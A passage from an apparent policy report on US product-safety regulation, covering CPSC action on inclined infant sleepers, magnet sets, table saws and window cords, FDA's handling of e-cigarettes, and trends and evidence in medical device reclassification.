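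This was the company's best argument. Babies die in cribs too, so a count of deaths means little without knowing how many babies used the product and for how long. But the Commission's staff thought the comparison was unfair because sales figures understated how many babies slept in cribs, which parents hand down and buy secondhand, and because it did not properly account for age. The company also presented a test in which 11 babies rolled more often in a crib than in its product, but all of them were at least 3.8 months old, and the company marketed the product mainly for newborns.

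The Commission then hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, to test babies on inclined surfaces. Her study cost $248,000, compared with Fisher-Price's $35 million in Rock 'n Play sales in 2017. Mannen and her team concluded in September 2019 that none of the inclined products they tested was safe for sleep. A baby who rolled onto its stomach had to work its abdominal muscles harder than on a flat surface, so it would tire sooner and might suffocate. They also found some evidence that the slope made rolling over easier.

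While she worked, the Commission could say little in public. On May 31, 2018, it issued an alert that reported deaths in inclined sleepers and urged parents to use the restraints, but did not name any brand.

### Disclosure, recall and ban

In early 2019 the Commission sent injury data to the magazine Consumer Reports and forgot to remove the names of manufacturers and products. It asked the magazine to destroy the data, and the magazine refused. Consumer Reports linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and asked the Commission for comment on April 1. The same day, the Commission told Fisher-Price that it would issue a warning, and gave the company 24 hours to respond instead of the usual 15 days.

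On April 4 Fisher-Price proposed a recall in which it would stop sales and send owners a new warning label. The Commission also wanted refunds. The two announced the recall on April 12, after Fisher-Price had sold about 4.7 million units.

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform concluded that the product might still have been on sale in 2021 without the accidental disclosure. That probably overstates the disclosure's role, since the Commission's head of compliance also cited new deaths and Mannen's preliminary findings. But the disclosure does explain why everything happened within two weeks. It also helped the Commission avoid a long legal process, because the Commission can't order a recall without an administrative case or a lawsuit. One in ten of the American infant daycare centers surveyed in 2020 still used inclined sleepers.

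In November 2019 the Commission changed its proposal to limit the slope to 10 degrees. It adopted the new version in June 2021, with effect from June 23, 2022. The rule requires any product sold for sleep for babies up to five months old to meet the bassinet standard if no other federal sleep standard covers it. A new kind of baby bed is therefore no longer exempt just because it is new.

Finnbin, which sold flat cardboard baby boxes, sued over the rule. It argued that the Commission could not use the faster route for baby products because the voluntary standard covered only inclined sleepers. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in August 2022.

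Congress went further than the rule with the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which President Biden signed on May 16, 2022. From November 12, the act banned inclined sleepers for babies up to a year old, regardless of when the sleepers were made. The Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association, a trade group, argued that Congress would have named rockers, swings and bouncers if it had meant to cover them. Iron Mountains, a design firm, said parents need somewhere to put an awake baby and might otherwise use a sofa.

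The Act covers products that companies "intended, marketed, or designed" for sleep. The word "designed" makes it harder for a company to escape the Act just by rewriting an advertisement or renaming a sleeper a soother. In CPSC's *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants* (2023), the Commission said that past marketing for sleep would be persuasive evidence of a product's design, and that soothing vibrations or a label warning only against "prolonged" sleep could be too.

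### High-powered magnets

Companies began selling sets of small, powerful magnetic balls in the United States around 2009, as desk toys for adults. If a child swallows two, they attract each other through the walls of the intestine, cut off its blood supply and may tear holes in it. In toys for children under 14, federal law already limited the strength of magnets small enough to swallow to a flux index of 50. The magnets in these sets measured 400 to 500, but sellers could avoid the limit by labeling the sets for older users.

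In May 2012 the Commission ordered the 13 leading distributors to report what they knew. By July, ten had agreed to stop selling the sets, and the Commission brought cases against the other three. It then proposed extending the toy limit to all magnet sets, and issued that rule in October 2014. By then the only remaining seller was Zen Magnets, a Colorado company, which challenged the rule in court.

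In November 2016 a divided panel of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down. Judge Ebel, writing for the majority, objected to the Commission's estimate that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year. The estimate rested on 86 emergency room reports, only nine of which definitely involved magnet sets. The Commission's data also stopped in June 2012, before its own enforcement reduced sales to fewer than 25,000 sets a year, compared with a total of 2.7 million from 2009 to 2012. Injuries had since fallen, and the Commission had not explained why the rule was still necessary. It also had not examined how much teachers and scientists needed the magnets, though physicists and a biology teacher had written to say they used them.

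The Commission had a sensible reason for using the older data, since sellers could come back, but it barely explained this, and the court would not supply the reasoning for it. The decision shows how a temporary measure that prevents injuries also weakens the statistical case for a permanent one.

Zen Magnets said it could find no other court decision striking down one of the Commission's rules since 1983. Nancy Nord, a former commissioner, called the outcome a lesson in due process. The sellers then did come back, which allows a rare comparison of injuries before, during and after a restriction:

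| Period | Magnet sets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to mid-2012 | On sale | Estimated ingestions of all magnets peaked at over 3,000 in 2012 |
| Mid-2012 to 2016 | Mostly off the market | Ingestions fell 13% a year from 2012 to 2015 |
| 2017 onward | Back on sale | Ingestions rose |

The figures for the first two periods come from *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, a medical case report that cites earlier studies. Calls to poison centers followed the same pattern. Leah Middelberg, an emergency doctor at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, and her colleagues counted 5,738 calls about magnets from 2008 to 2019. The yearly average was a third lower in 2012 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2011. But 39% of the calls came in 2018 and 2019, roughly 1,100 a year, compared with about 350 a year over the previous decade.

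This is stronger evidence than most before-and-after comparisons, because injuries fell when the magnets left the market and rose when they returned. But it shows the effect of removing the magnets, and the 2014 rule was only partly responsible for their removal. Sales had collapsed in 2012, almost three years before the rule took effect in April 2015. *Magnet Ingestion in Children Management Guidelines and Prevention*, a medical review, links the fall in patients to the 2014 rule, but the timing suggests that the agreements the Commission negotiated with sellers contributed more. The poison center records also include ordinary magnets, such as those on refrigerators.

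The Commission issued a new rule in September 2022. It set the same strength limit but covered jewelry and other amusements as well as magnet sets, and exempted magnets sold only to schools, researchers and professionals. This time the Commission based its main estimate on injuries it could clearly tie to these products, more than 700 a year from 2017 to 2021. It estimated that these injuries cost society $51.8 million a year and that the rule would cost between $2 million and $35 million.

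Hobby groups sued, arguing that the rise in swallowed magnets after 2016 did not prove the court's decision was the cause, since children were swallowing more small objects of every kind. In *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Nancy Moritz replied that magnet injuries had started rising first. The groups also called the cost figures guesswork. The Commission had admitted that it could not measure how much buyers valued the magnets, but it had asked for data and nobody had sent any. The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule on March 3, 2025.

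The sellers' strongest objection was that the standard was unfair to adults. A magnet weak enough to be safe inside a child makes a poor version of a toy that adults like, so the standard works much like a ban on a product they can use safely. Zen had made that argument in 2016, but the court did not need to decide it. The Commission answered that warnings and age limits had not worked, because children got hold of loose magnets that no longer had a label. Recalls had not worked either. The Commission carried out 20 between 2010 and May 2022, covering more than 13.8 million units, but imitations kept replacing the recalled products.

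### Table saws

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw whose blade stops within milliseconds of touching skin. The blade carries a small electrical signal, and a brake engages when contact with a finger changes that signal. Gass offered the invention to the large toolmakers, but they turned it down. In April 2003 he and others petitioned the Commission to require such a system on every table saw. He also founded SawStop to sell his own saws.

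The Commission did not propose a rule until May 2017. The rule would have required a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe that moved toward the blade at a meter per second. The Commission estimated that table saw blades caused about 54,800 medically treated injuries a year, and that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by at least $625 million a year. It revised the proposal in 2023 but never issued a final rule.

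Toolmakers had a serious objection to a mandatory rule. SawStop held many patents on the technology, so competitors might have had to buy licenses from the man who had asked for the rule. When Bosch launched a saw with a different safety system, SawStop won an order barring its import. Anyone who wanted the protection could already buy a SawStop, and the rule would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. Some buyers might then have kept old saws or used more dangerous tools instead.

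In 2024 SawStop promised to give up an important patent if the rule became final. This weakened the monopoly argument but did not remove it, because the company held other patents. The toolmakers' alternative was a voluntary standard requiring better blade guards. The Commission's staff found no clear fall in injuries after manufacturers adopted it, and many users take the guards off.

The Commission had far better injury data for table saws than for magnets or sleepers, but it did not finish the saw rule. Most of the victims were adults who knew a saw was dangerous, and no scandal or hidden defect forced the Commission to act.

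### Window coverings

About nine young children a year strangled to death in the cords of blinds and shades in the United States. The industry revised its voluntary standard several times after the 1990s. From December 2018 the standard required ready-made blinds to have no cords, or none that a child could reach, but it still allowed cords on custom-made blinds. In November 2022 the Commission issued a rule to extend this requirement to custom-made ones by the end of May 2023.

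The Window Covering Manufacturers Association sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in September 2023. The court held that the Commission had not let the public comment on the injury data behind the rule, had erred in weighing costs and benefits, and had chosen an arbitrary compliance date. The Commission had estimated that the rule's costs would exceed its measurable benefits. The Act requires only a "reasonable relationship" between the two, but this estimate left the Commission little room for error.

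The manufacturers could argue that their committee was already solving the problem without a rule that gave custom shops six months to redesign their products. In 2022 they had revised the voluntary standard to remove most dangerous cords from custom blinds, starting in June 2024. Families got safer blinds, but a year later than they would have under the rule. Pressure from the Commission probably contributed to the revision, and the Commission has less power over a firm that ignores a voluntary standard than over one that breaks a rule.

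### Delay and the cost of resistance

| | Inclined sleepers | Magnet sets |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | October 2009 | About 2009 |
| First official warning | May 31, 2018 | 2011 |
| Formal proposal | April 7, 2017; revised November 12, 2019 | September 4, 2012; again January 10, 2022 |
| Stricter duties bind | June 23, 2022 | April 2015, until November 2016; again October 21, 2022 |

The Commission first proposed a rule for inclined sleepers more than a year before the first public warning, because it was trying to write an existing standard into law and had not yet decided that the product was dangerous.

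Fisher-Price resisted stricter rules through its position on the standards committee, which took only some of an engineer's time and kept the sleeper's slope legal without a lawsuit. Zen fought in court for two years, and its victory left magnet sellers without a rule for almost six years. Standards for baby products are harder to overturn in court because the Commission doesn't need to prove that their benefits justify their costs. The toolmakers never had to sue over a final rule, since their arguments about price and patents helped keep the Commission from issuing one.

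### The Commission in 2026

In 2025 President Trump removed three Democratic CPSC commissioners, and the Supreme Court let the removals stand while the commissioners challenged them in court. Consumer Reports' *Statement on Supreme Court decision to allow firing of CPSC commissioners* warned that this threatened the agency's independence. The Commission later lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to conduct business. It regained one on September 8, 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Karen Sessions and Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*. It has three of a possible five members.

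The administration's budget plans for fiscal year 2027 would move the Commission's work into the health department. In May 2026, 139 groups and individuals asked Congress to keep the Commission independent, according to Consumer Federation of America's *139 Stakeholders Urge Congress to Protect the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026). Former staff told Consumer Reports they feared the agency was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. Feldman says the agency is delivering record enforcement, and in October the Commission announced that its inspector general had credited its leaders with progress on old management problems.

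However, record enforcement doesn't produce new rules, which take staff and several years of analysis. The magnet rule and the sleeper ban remain in force. Trista Hamsmith sought a safety rule for toys after her 18-month-old daughter swallowed a button battery and died, but the rule has not moved forward, according to CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*.

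## Electronic cigarettes: a product that fitted no tier, 2007 to 2025

Electronic cigarettes, battery-powered devices that heat a nicotine liquid into an aerosol, reached the United States around 2007. For about nine years no federal agency had working rules for them, whereas magnet sets and table saws had a federal regulator from the day they went on sale. Electronic cigarettes could have counted as drug-delivery devices, which need approval before sale, or as tobacco products, which have had their own law since 2009, depending mainly on what their makers said they were for.

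### Pleasure or treatment

Makers of nicotine gum and patches sell them as a way to quit smoking, and FDA approved them as drugs that are safe and effective for that use. NJOY, an early importer of e-cigarettes, said it sold its product for "smoking pleasure." Its competitor Smoking Everywhere offered assorted flavors, and the district judge who reviewed its advertising found that the main message was that "smoking electronic cigarettes is fun and exciting," according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Smoking Everywhere v. Food and Drug Administration*.

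In April 2009 FDA refused entry to a shipment of NJOY's e-cigarettes as unapproved drug-device combinations, and both companies went to court. FDA had a reasonable argument, because the legal definition of a drug covers products intended to treat disease and also those intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body," which nicotine does.

FDA had used the same argument in 1996 to claim power over ordinary cigarettes, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2000. The Court reasoned that drug law would have forced FDA to ban cigarettes because they could never be safe, yet Congress had passed six tobacco statutes on the assumption that sales would continue. In June 2009, two months after FDA stopped NJOY's shipment, Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act, which gave FDA power over any product "made or derived from tobacco," except those that count as drugs or devices.

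In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the D.C. Circuit ruled for NJOY. The majority read the 2000 decision as covering every tobacco product sold without therapeutic claims. NJOY's nicotine came from tobacco plants, so FDA could regulate its e-cigarettes only under the new tobacco law unless the company made therapeutic claims for them.

Judge Merrick Garland agreed with the result but based his decision on the words "derived from" in the 2009 Act, not on the majority's reasoning. He pointed out that FDA had approved nicotine gum, so the Supreme Court's reason for keeping cigarettes out of drug law did not apply to nicotine alone. The majority's reading would also make a syringe of nicotine a tobacco product. In 1987, FDA had claimed drug authority over the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a nearly identical nicotine inhaler, although its maker made no health claims.

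The ruling gave companies an odd incentive. A company that showed in a good trial that its e-cigarette helped smokers quit, and then advertised the result, would need drug approval. A company that advertised flavor and fun would not. (Makers of companion chatbots later stayed out of device law with vaguer claims about wellness.)

### Six years without rules

The D.C. Circuit thought an injunction against FDA would do the public little harm, because the agency had "unquestioned Tobacco Act authority" to deal with any danger. But FDA could not yet use that authority over e-cigarettes, because the Act applied immediately only to cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. FDA first had to issue a rule "deeming" other tobacco products to be covered.

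FDA said in April 2011 that it would do this. It proposed the rule in April 2014 and issued it in May 2016. The rule took effect on August 8, five years and eight months after the court's decision. In 2015, a San Francisco company launched Juul, a small device with a strong, smooth nicotine liquid.

Some people had urged FDA to scale its rules to each product's health risk and its popularity with teenagers. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Next move?* (2016), FDA instead applied largely uniform standards to everything from cigars to e-cigarettes, varying mainly the warning labels.

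Uniform rules were harder on e-cigarettes than on cigarettes. The Act exempts tobacco products that were on the market on February 15, 2007, and lets the maker of a newer product show that it is equivalent to an older one. No e-cigarette was on sale by then, so every model needed a full application showing that selling it was "appropriate for the protection of the public health," while a cigarette brand from 2006 needed no application. The cutoff date in the 1976 device law had helped makers of new implants, who could point to an older one, but the cutoff in tobacco law protected cigarettes, the most dangerous product in the category, from newer competitors.

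### Postponed deadlines and the rise in teenage use

Enforcing the rule at once would have made every e-cigarette illegal, so FDA gave companies until November 2018 to apply and let their products stay on sale for another year while it reviewed the applications. In August 2017, under a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, it moved the application deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it reached a decision, with no time limit. Gottlieb hoped smokers would switch to less harmful products and wanted time to write clearer standards for applications.

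The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued in 2018. In May 2019 Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, struck down the postponement. He held that FDA could not suspend the Act's review requirement across the board, and that it should have asked for public comment first. The plaintiffs wanted applications due within 120 days, according to Midpage's case summary, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. FDA*. Grimm allowed ten months, and the pandemic later pushed the deadline to September 9, 2020. Companies that applied on time could keep selling for up to a year during the review.

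While the case was under way, teenage use rose sharply. The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students each year whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days.

| Year | High school students who had |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% |
| 2025 | 7.1% |

In November 2018 Gottlieb spoke of "astonishing increases in kids' use of e-cigarettes." In a letter to Grimm, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) and the other plaintiffs said the 2017 postponement was responsible for the increases "at least in significant part."

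The dates fit that claim poorly. Juul was already on sale when the 2016 rule took effect, so under the original schedule it could have stayed on the market until November 2019, months after that year's survey ended. The postponement may still have mattered indirectly, since a company that had to convince FDA by late 2018 that its product was good for public health would have had a reason to market it carefully. But FDA's delay in issuing the rule after the *Sottera* decision probably mattered more, because Juul would have needed permission before its first sale if the rule had come before 2015.

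### The lung injuries of 2019

In August 2019, American hospitals began reporting severe lung damage in young, mostly healthy people who had been vaping. By February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 2,807 people who were hospitalized or died, including 68 who died.

Officials acted before they knew the cause. CDC advised people to consider not using any e-cigarettes. On September 11, President Trump announced that FDA would remove flavored e-cigarettes from the market. Massachusetts banned sales of all vaping products, including those with nicotine, for four months.

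Most of the injuries came from cannabis cartridges. Of about 2,000 patients who told investigators what they had used, 82% reported vaping THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, and 14% reported using only nicotine. The 14% is probably too high, because laboratory tests found traces of THC in most of the patients who had denied using it. CDC researchers tested lung fluid from 51 patients and found vitamin E acetate, an oil that illicit sellers used to dilute THC, in 48 of them and in none of 99 healthy people.

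A stricter tier for nicotine products could not have prevented these injuries. Federal law already placed cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest schedule, and dealers sold the cartridges anyway. Yet the outbreak increased the pressure for action on flavored nicotine. FDA already had a separate reason to act, because teenage use had more than doubled in two years. Gottlieb had proposed limits on flavors in March 2019, before anyone reported the outbreak.

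The confusion left some smokers with little reason to switch to e-cigarettes. In a national survey, the share of adults who thought e-cigarettes were more harmful than cigarettes rose from about 7% in 2018 to 28% in 2020, though the survey can't show how much of that increase came from the outbreak.

### Ways around the new rules

In early 2020 FDA announced that it would act first against flavored cartridges, the type Juul sold, except tobacco and menthol ones. Teenagers moved to disposable e-cigarettes, which still came in fruit and candy flavors. FDA later reported a "ten-fold increase" in high schoolers' use of flavored disposables, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit brought by health groups.

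Other makers announced that their nicotine was synthetic and that FDA had no power over it, because the Act covered nicotine "made or derived from tobacco." In March 2022, Congress extended the Act's definition of a tobacco product to include nicotine from any source. Makers had until May 14 to apply for authorization, and after July 13 they could not legally sell a synthetic product without it, even if FDA was still reviewing the application. These deadlines prevented FDA from repeating its 2017 postponement for synthetic products.

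### The refused applications

FDA refused more than a million applications for flavored products in 2021, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). It usually found that the company had not shown that its flavors helped adult smokers enough to outweigh their appeal to teenagers.

Two of the companies, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, sold liquids with names like "Jimmy the Juice Peachy Strawberry." They argued that FDA had told them what evidence to send and then judged them by a different standard. Other federal appeals courts rejected such challenges, but the Fifth Circuit agreed with the companies and called FDA's conduct a "regulatory switcheroo." Other companies then flocked to that circuit, according to arguments made to the Supreme Court in a related case (Robinson, 2025, *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub*).

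The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Fifth Circuit's ruling on April 2, 2025. According to Howe, in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that FDA's guidance showed an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance," but that its refusals were consistent enough with what it had told applicants. FDA had called the companies' plans for keeping products away from minors "critical" but never considered them, and the Court sent that one issue back to the Fifth Circuit.

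Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but this case was about how FDA had weighed evidence and explained its decision, and courts still give agencies leeway on those questions. The companies were also in a weaker position than Zen Magnets had been, because the tobacco law required them to prove their case before selling anything.

### Smokers who switch and teenagers who start

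The best evidence that e-cigarettes help smokers quit comes from randomized trials. In one, Peter Hajek of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to e-cigarettes or to products such as gum and patches, with counseling for both groups. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the others. A Cochrane review that pooled several such trials found a smaller gain, about three or four extra quitters for every 100 smokers.

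Those trials gave volunteers free products and support, which people who buy e-cigarettes at a gas station don't get. In Hajek's trial, 80% of the people who quit smoking with e-cigarettes were still vaping a year later, while 9% of the successful quitters in the other group were still using gum or patches. People who think nicotine addiction is itself the harm see that as a partial failure, but it is close to a success for people mainly worried about cancer and heart disease, because smoke causes most of the damage.

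The evidence on teenagers is mostly observational. Samir Soneji of Dartmouth and his colleagues combined nine studies that had followed about 17,000 teenagers and young adults. Those who had tried e-cigarettes had roughly three and a half times the odds of later trying a cigarette, after adjusting for other risk factors. But teenagers who try one risky thing are more likely to try another, and the adjustments can't fully account for that. Meanwhile, smoking among high school students fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 8.1% in 2018 and below 2% by 2024. If vaping had led large numbers of teenagers into smoking, the rate should have risen, or at least stopped falling.

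That weakens the gateway argument, but it doesn't make teenage vaping harmless. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) estimated that 1.44 million middle and high school students were using e-cigarettes, and that 27.5% of them vaped every day. The estimates come from the national survey of 23,630 students, but only 36% of the schools approached took part. Almost nine in ten of the students who vaped used flavors other than tobacco. Nearly two-thirds used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand that FDA has not authorized, so a strict tier had not stopped them from getting an unauthorized product.

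Both sides can be right about their own group, and the law requires FDA to weigh both groups together. FDA asked whether a flavored product helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one, which teenagers like less. Menthol products from Juul and NJOY passed that test. Fruit flavors from the company Glas did not, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*. In a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely, but those using mango and blueberry did not do significantly better than those using tobacco flavor.

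FDA authorized the Glas flavors anyway in May 2026, the first it had authorized other than tobacco and menthol. It reasoned that teenagers were unlikely to use them because the device works only near the phone of an adult who has verified their age with a government ID. The same week, it said it would generally not prioritize action against unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications it had accepted for review. Staff who enforce the vaping rules learned of this policy the night before the announcement, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

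Health groups sued in July, in the same Maryland court that had struck down the 2017 postponement. The new policy is narrower than that postponement in one respect, because companies must have filed an application. According to National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026), the policy also does not make unauthorized products legal.

| Electronic cigarettes, United States | Date |
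|---|---|
| First sale | About 2007 |
| First official warning | July 2009 |
| Formal proposal | April 2014 |
| Stricter duties bind | August 8, 2016; applications due September 9, 2020 |

In July 2009, FDA warned that it had found traces of toxic chemicals in some e-cigarette cartridges. Companies did not have to submit evidence about their products until eleven years later.

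## Why most device reclassifications since 2013 have gone downward

Vaginal mesh, Australian codeine and electronic cigarettes all ended up under stricter duties, but most medical devices that FDA reclassifies move to a lower risk class. Since 2012 Congress has required FDA to post the devices it reclassifies each year. FDA's list for 2013 to 2025 has 43 entries, of which 33 moved down and 10 moved up.

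### The upward moves

The list counts some devices more than once. Four of the ten upward entries are kinds of blood lancet, the small blade that pricks a finger for a blood test, and two are kinds of vaginal mesh. Grouped by the regulation that covers them, the upward moves come to six:

- tanning lamps (2014)
- vaginal mesh for prolapse (2016)
- instruments for implanting pelvic mesh (2017)
- rapid influenza tests (2017)
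- surgical staplers for internal use (2021)
- blood lancets (2021)

Only the mesh started in class II. The other five came from class I.

Grouped the same way, the downward entries come to 29, so about five in six moves went down. Upward and downward moves through 2021 total 30, which agrees with the "approximately 30" that *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023) reported for those years. FDA's list shows no upward move after 2021. According to PolicyRisk, FDA moved bone growth stimulators down to class II in May 2026 (*FDA Downgrades Bone Stimulators to Easier Approval Class*) and did the same in September for a group of genetic tests that match cancer patients to drugs (*Cancer Tests Downgraded to Class II*).

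Tanning lamps took decades to move to a stricter class. FDA began requiring a warning label about skin cancer at the end of the 1970s, when tanning beds were new to the United States. In 2009 the World Health Organization's cancer agency put tanning devices in its highest category of carcinogens, and in 2013 FDA proposed moving the lamps to class II. Reclassification required makers to get 510(k) clearance and label the lamps as unsuitable for anyone under 18.

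Surgeons use internal staplers to cut and seal bowel, lung and blood vessels. In March 2019 FDA warned hospitals that it had received more than 41,000 reports of problems with staplers and staples since 2011, including 366 deaths. Manufacturers had sent many of these as summary reports that FDA did not publish. FDA proposed moving the staplers into a stricter risk category less than seven weeks after the warning, but it had been receiving the reports for eight years.

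| | Tanning lamps | Surgical staplers for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Before 1976; tanning beds in the late 1970s | 1960s |
| First official warning | 1979 at the latest | March 2019 at the latest |
| Formal proposal | May 2013 | April 24, 2019 |
| Stricter duties bind | September 2014 | Late 2021 |

### Why moves down are commoner

Device types that appeared after May 1976 start in class III whatever their risk, so the safer ones can only move down.

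A second reason is the backlog of class III devices from before 1976. FDA began reviewing the last 26 types in 2009 and finished ten years later. Class III is the top class, so none could move up. Mooghali and colleagues found that FDA moved ten down, kept ten in class III and split six, putting the familiar uses in class II and the riskier ones in class III. This program may account for up to 16 of the 24 downward moves through 2021.

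Many of those moves loosened regulation very little. The 26 device types were already reaching the market through 510(k), so those that moved to class II kept the same route and often gained special controls. The rules changed more for the types that stayed in class III, because their makers now needed premarket approval. FDA kept automated external defibrillators in class III after more than 40 recalls in three years affected over 2 million of them. Its list of reclassifications omits this kind of tightening, including the 2016 demand for evidence on metal-on-metal hips.

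The list also leaves out some loosening, such as FDA's 2026 easing for wellness products and its plan to exempt certain unclassified devices from review before sale, which RAPS reported in *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*.

Manufacturers also have a strong financial reason to request a lower risk class for their devices. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, dealing with FDA cost an average of $75 million for a device that needed premarket approval and $24 million for one that needed 510(k) clearance. According to an investor newsletter, *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (Gayed, 2026), FDA's filing fees alone are now $636,732 for premarket approval and $28,653 for 510(k) clearance. The newsletter also reports that FDA proposed in November 2026 to move another group of cancer tests to class II, at the request of one of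 the two dominant makers of those tests.

Anyone may petition FDA to reclassify a device, but manufacturers have no reason to ask for stricter treatment of their own products, and patients who want a device moved to a stricter class don't have manufacturers' budgets. Both petitions on metal-on-metal hips asked for class II rather than the stricter class III.

Established companies sometimes oppose moving a device to a lower class, because premarket approval keeps competitors out. In the early 1980s a group of contact lens makers asked FDA to put rigid gas-permeable lenses in a lower class. FDA agreed, then reversed itself after objections, mainly from companies that already had approvals. The D.C. Circuit upheld the reversal in 1985, though it described FDA's pace on such matters as "glacial." Ethicon, which had about 80% of the market for absorbable stitches, sued when FDA moved them to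 class II, and lost in 1991.

FDA needs evidence to move a device to a lower or a higher risk class, but evidence for a move down is easier to get because manufacturers and surgeons want the change and will collect it. For a move up, FDA has to find the evidence itself, often in incomplete injury reports, and the companies that know most about the device usually oppose the change.

### Pedicle screws

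A tier that is too strict can also do harm, and it can stay in place for a long time, as it did for pedicle screws. Surgeons drive these screws into the thick bony stalks of the vertebrae and connect them with rods to hold the spine still while the bones fuse. *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws* (Sussman, Albayar and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of their regulation. In 1984 a company asked FDA to clear the screws through 510(k). FDA refused and put them in class III because a misplaced or broken screw could damage the spinal cord.

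By 1992 FDA had acknowledged that surgeons were using the screws so widely outside approved studies that the screws counted as standard care. The next year it asked for all the available data. Surgeons' societies and 25 manufacturers responded with a nationwide study of past patients, and in 1994 an expert panel recommended class II for some uses. FDA made that change in July 1998. It did not move the same screws to class II for degenerative disc disease, one of the panel's main worries, until December 2016.

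Neck screws took even longer to reclassify. FDA left them out of the 1998 rule for lack of evidence. A panel favored class II in 2012, but FDA did not propose the change until March 2016 and finished it in April 2019. The literature review behind the proposal stopped at July 2012, so the delay added no newer studies to it.

The strict class did not keep the screws from patients, since doctors may use a device for purposes that FDA has not approved. But two neurosurgeons' societies told FDA in 2010 that the mismatch exposed surgeons to lawsuits and led insurers to wrongly deny coverage. Sussman and colleagues rely on these complaints and don't count the patients affected, so the size of the harm is unclear. FDA's caution also had some value, because the large study of past patients appeared only after FDA had asked for data, and surgeons might never have done it if the screws had gone straight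 into class II.

### Rogers's study of moves down

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, has done the most thorough work on what happens after FDA moves a type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), he compiled FDA's reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and studied two groups. The first was 12 device types that FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. He excluded moves that companies had petitioned for because those tend to come just as a technology is taking off. The second was 56 device types, such as ventilator tubing, that moved from class II to class I in the late 1990s.

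He compared each type's record before and after the move with the record of similar types that had not moved. If patents on contact lenses rose after the move but patents on comparable devices rose just as much, the move would get no credit. He used three comparison groups:

- types with similar numbers of patents, submissions or injuries in the five years before the move, which he preferred
- types that treat similar conditions
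- types that FDA moved down only after his study period

The reclassified device types and their matches had followed similar trends in the decade before reclassification, which makes it more likely that reclassification caused the later differences.

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and FDA submissions up 140% to 337% | Patents up about 62%, not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
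| New companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries reported | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

The 600% increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because it was a rise from about one new company per device type every ten years to roughly seven. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Patents filed after a move from class III to class II drew two to three times as many citations, so the extra patents were probably not trivial.

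The price results are weaker. Rogers measured what insurers paid for outpatient procedures, not what hospitals paid for devices, and he could link only 3 of the 12 types in the first group and 15 of the 56 in the second to particular procedures. He made the links with a language model and judged them more accurate than links made by professional medical coders, but with the coders' links, the price drop for the second group shrank to about 13%. Because the result changes this much with the matching method, it is better read as a range.

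The most surprising result is that injuries fell among devices that moved to class I. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. In the 1990s courts often let makers of class II devices defend themselves by pointing to their compliance with FDA's rules, and a company lost that defense when its device moved to class I. Bigger companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. When FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after the defense was no longer available, injuries did not change.

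That pattern fits the explanation, but the timing fits less well. The Supreme Court had already weakened the defense in 1996, two years before FDA made the moves in the second group. Lower courts may have taken time to follow, so some of the protection could have survived until 1998. Injury reports are also an unreliable measure, as vaginal mesh showed, though Rogers got similar results when he adjusted for how often doctors used the devices.

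He also estimated that moving a device type from class III to class II stops making injuries more severe once the type has been around for about 30 years, and that a move from class II to class I stops doing so after about 63 years. More than 80% of class III types are past 30 years, but only a quarter of class II types are past 63, which suggests caution about moving the other class II types. Both thresholds are rough guides at best, because they come from fitting straight lines to a modest number of device types.

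### Are stricter tiers safer?

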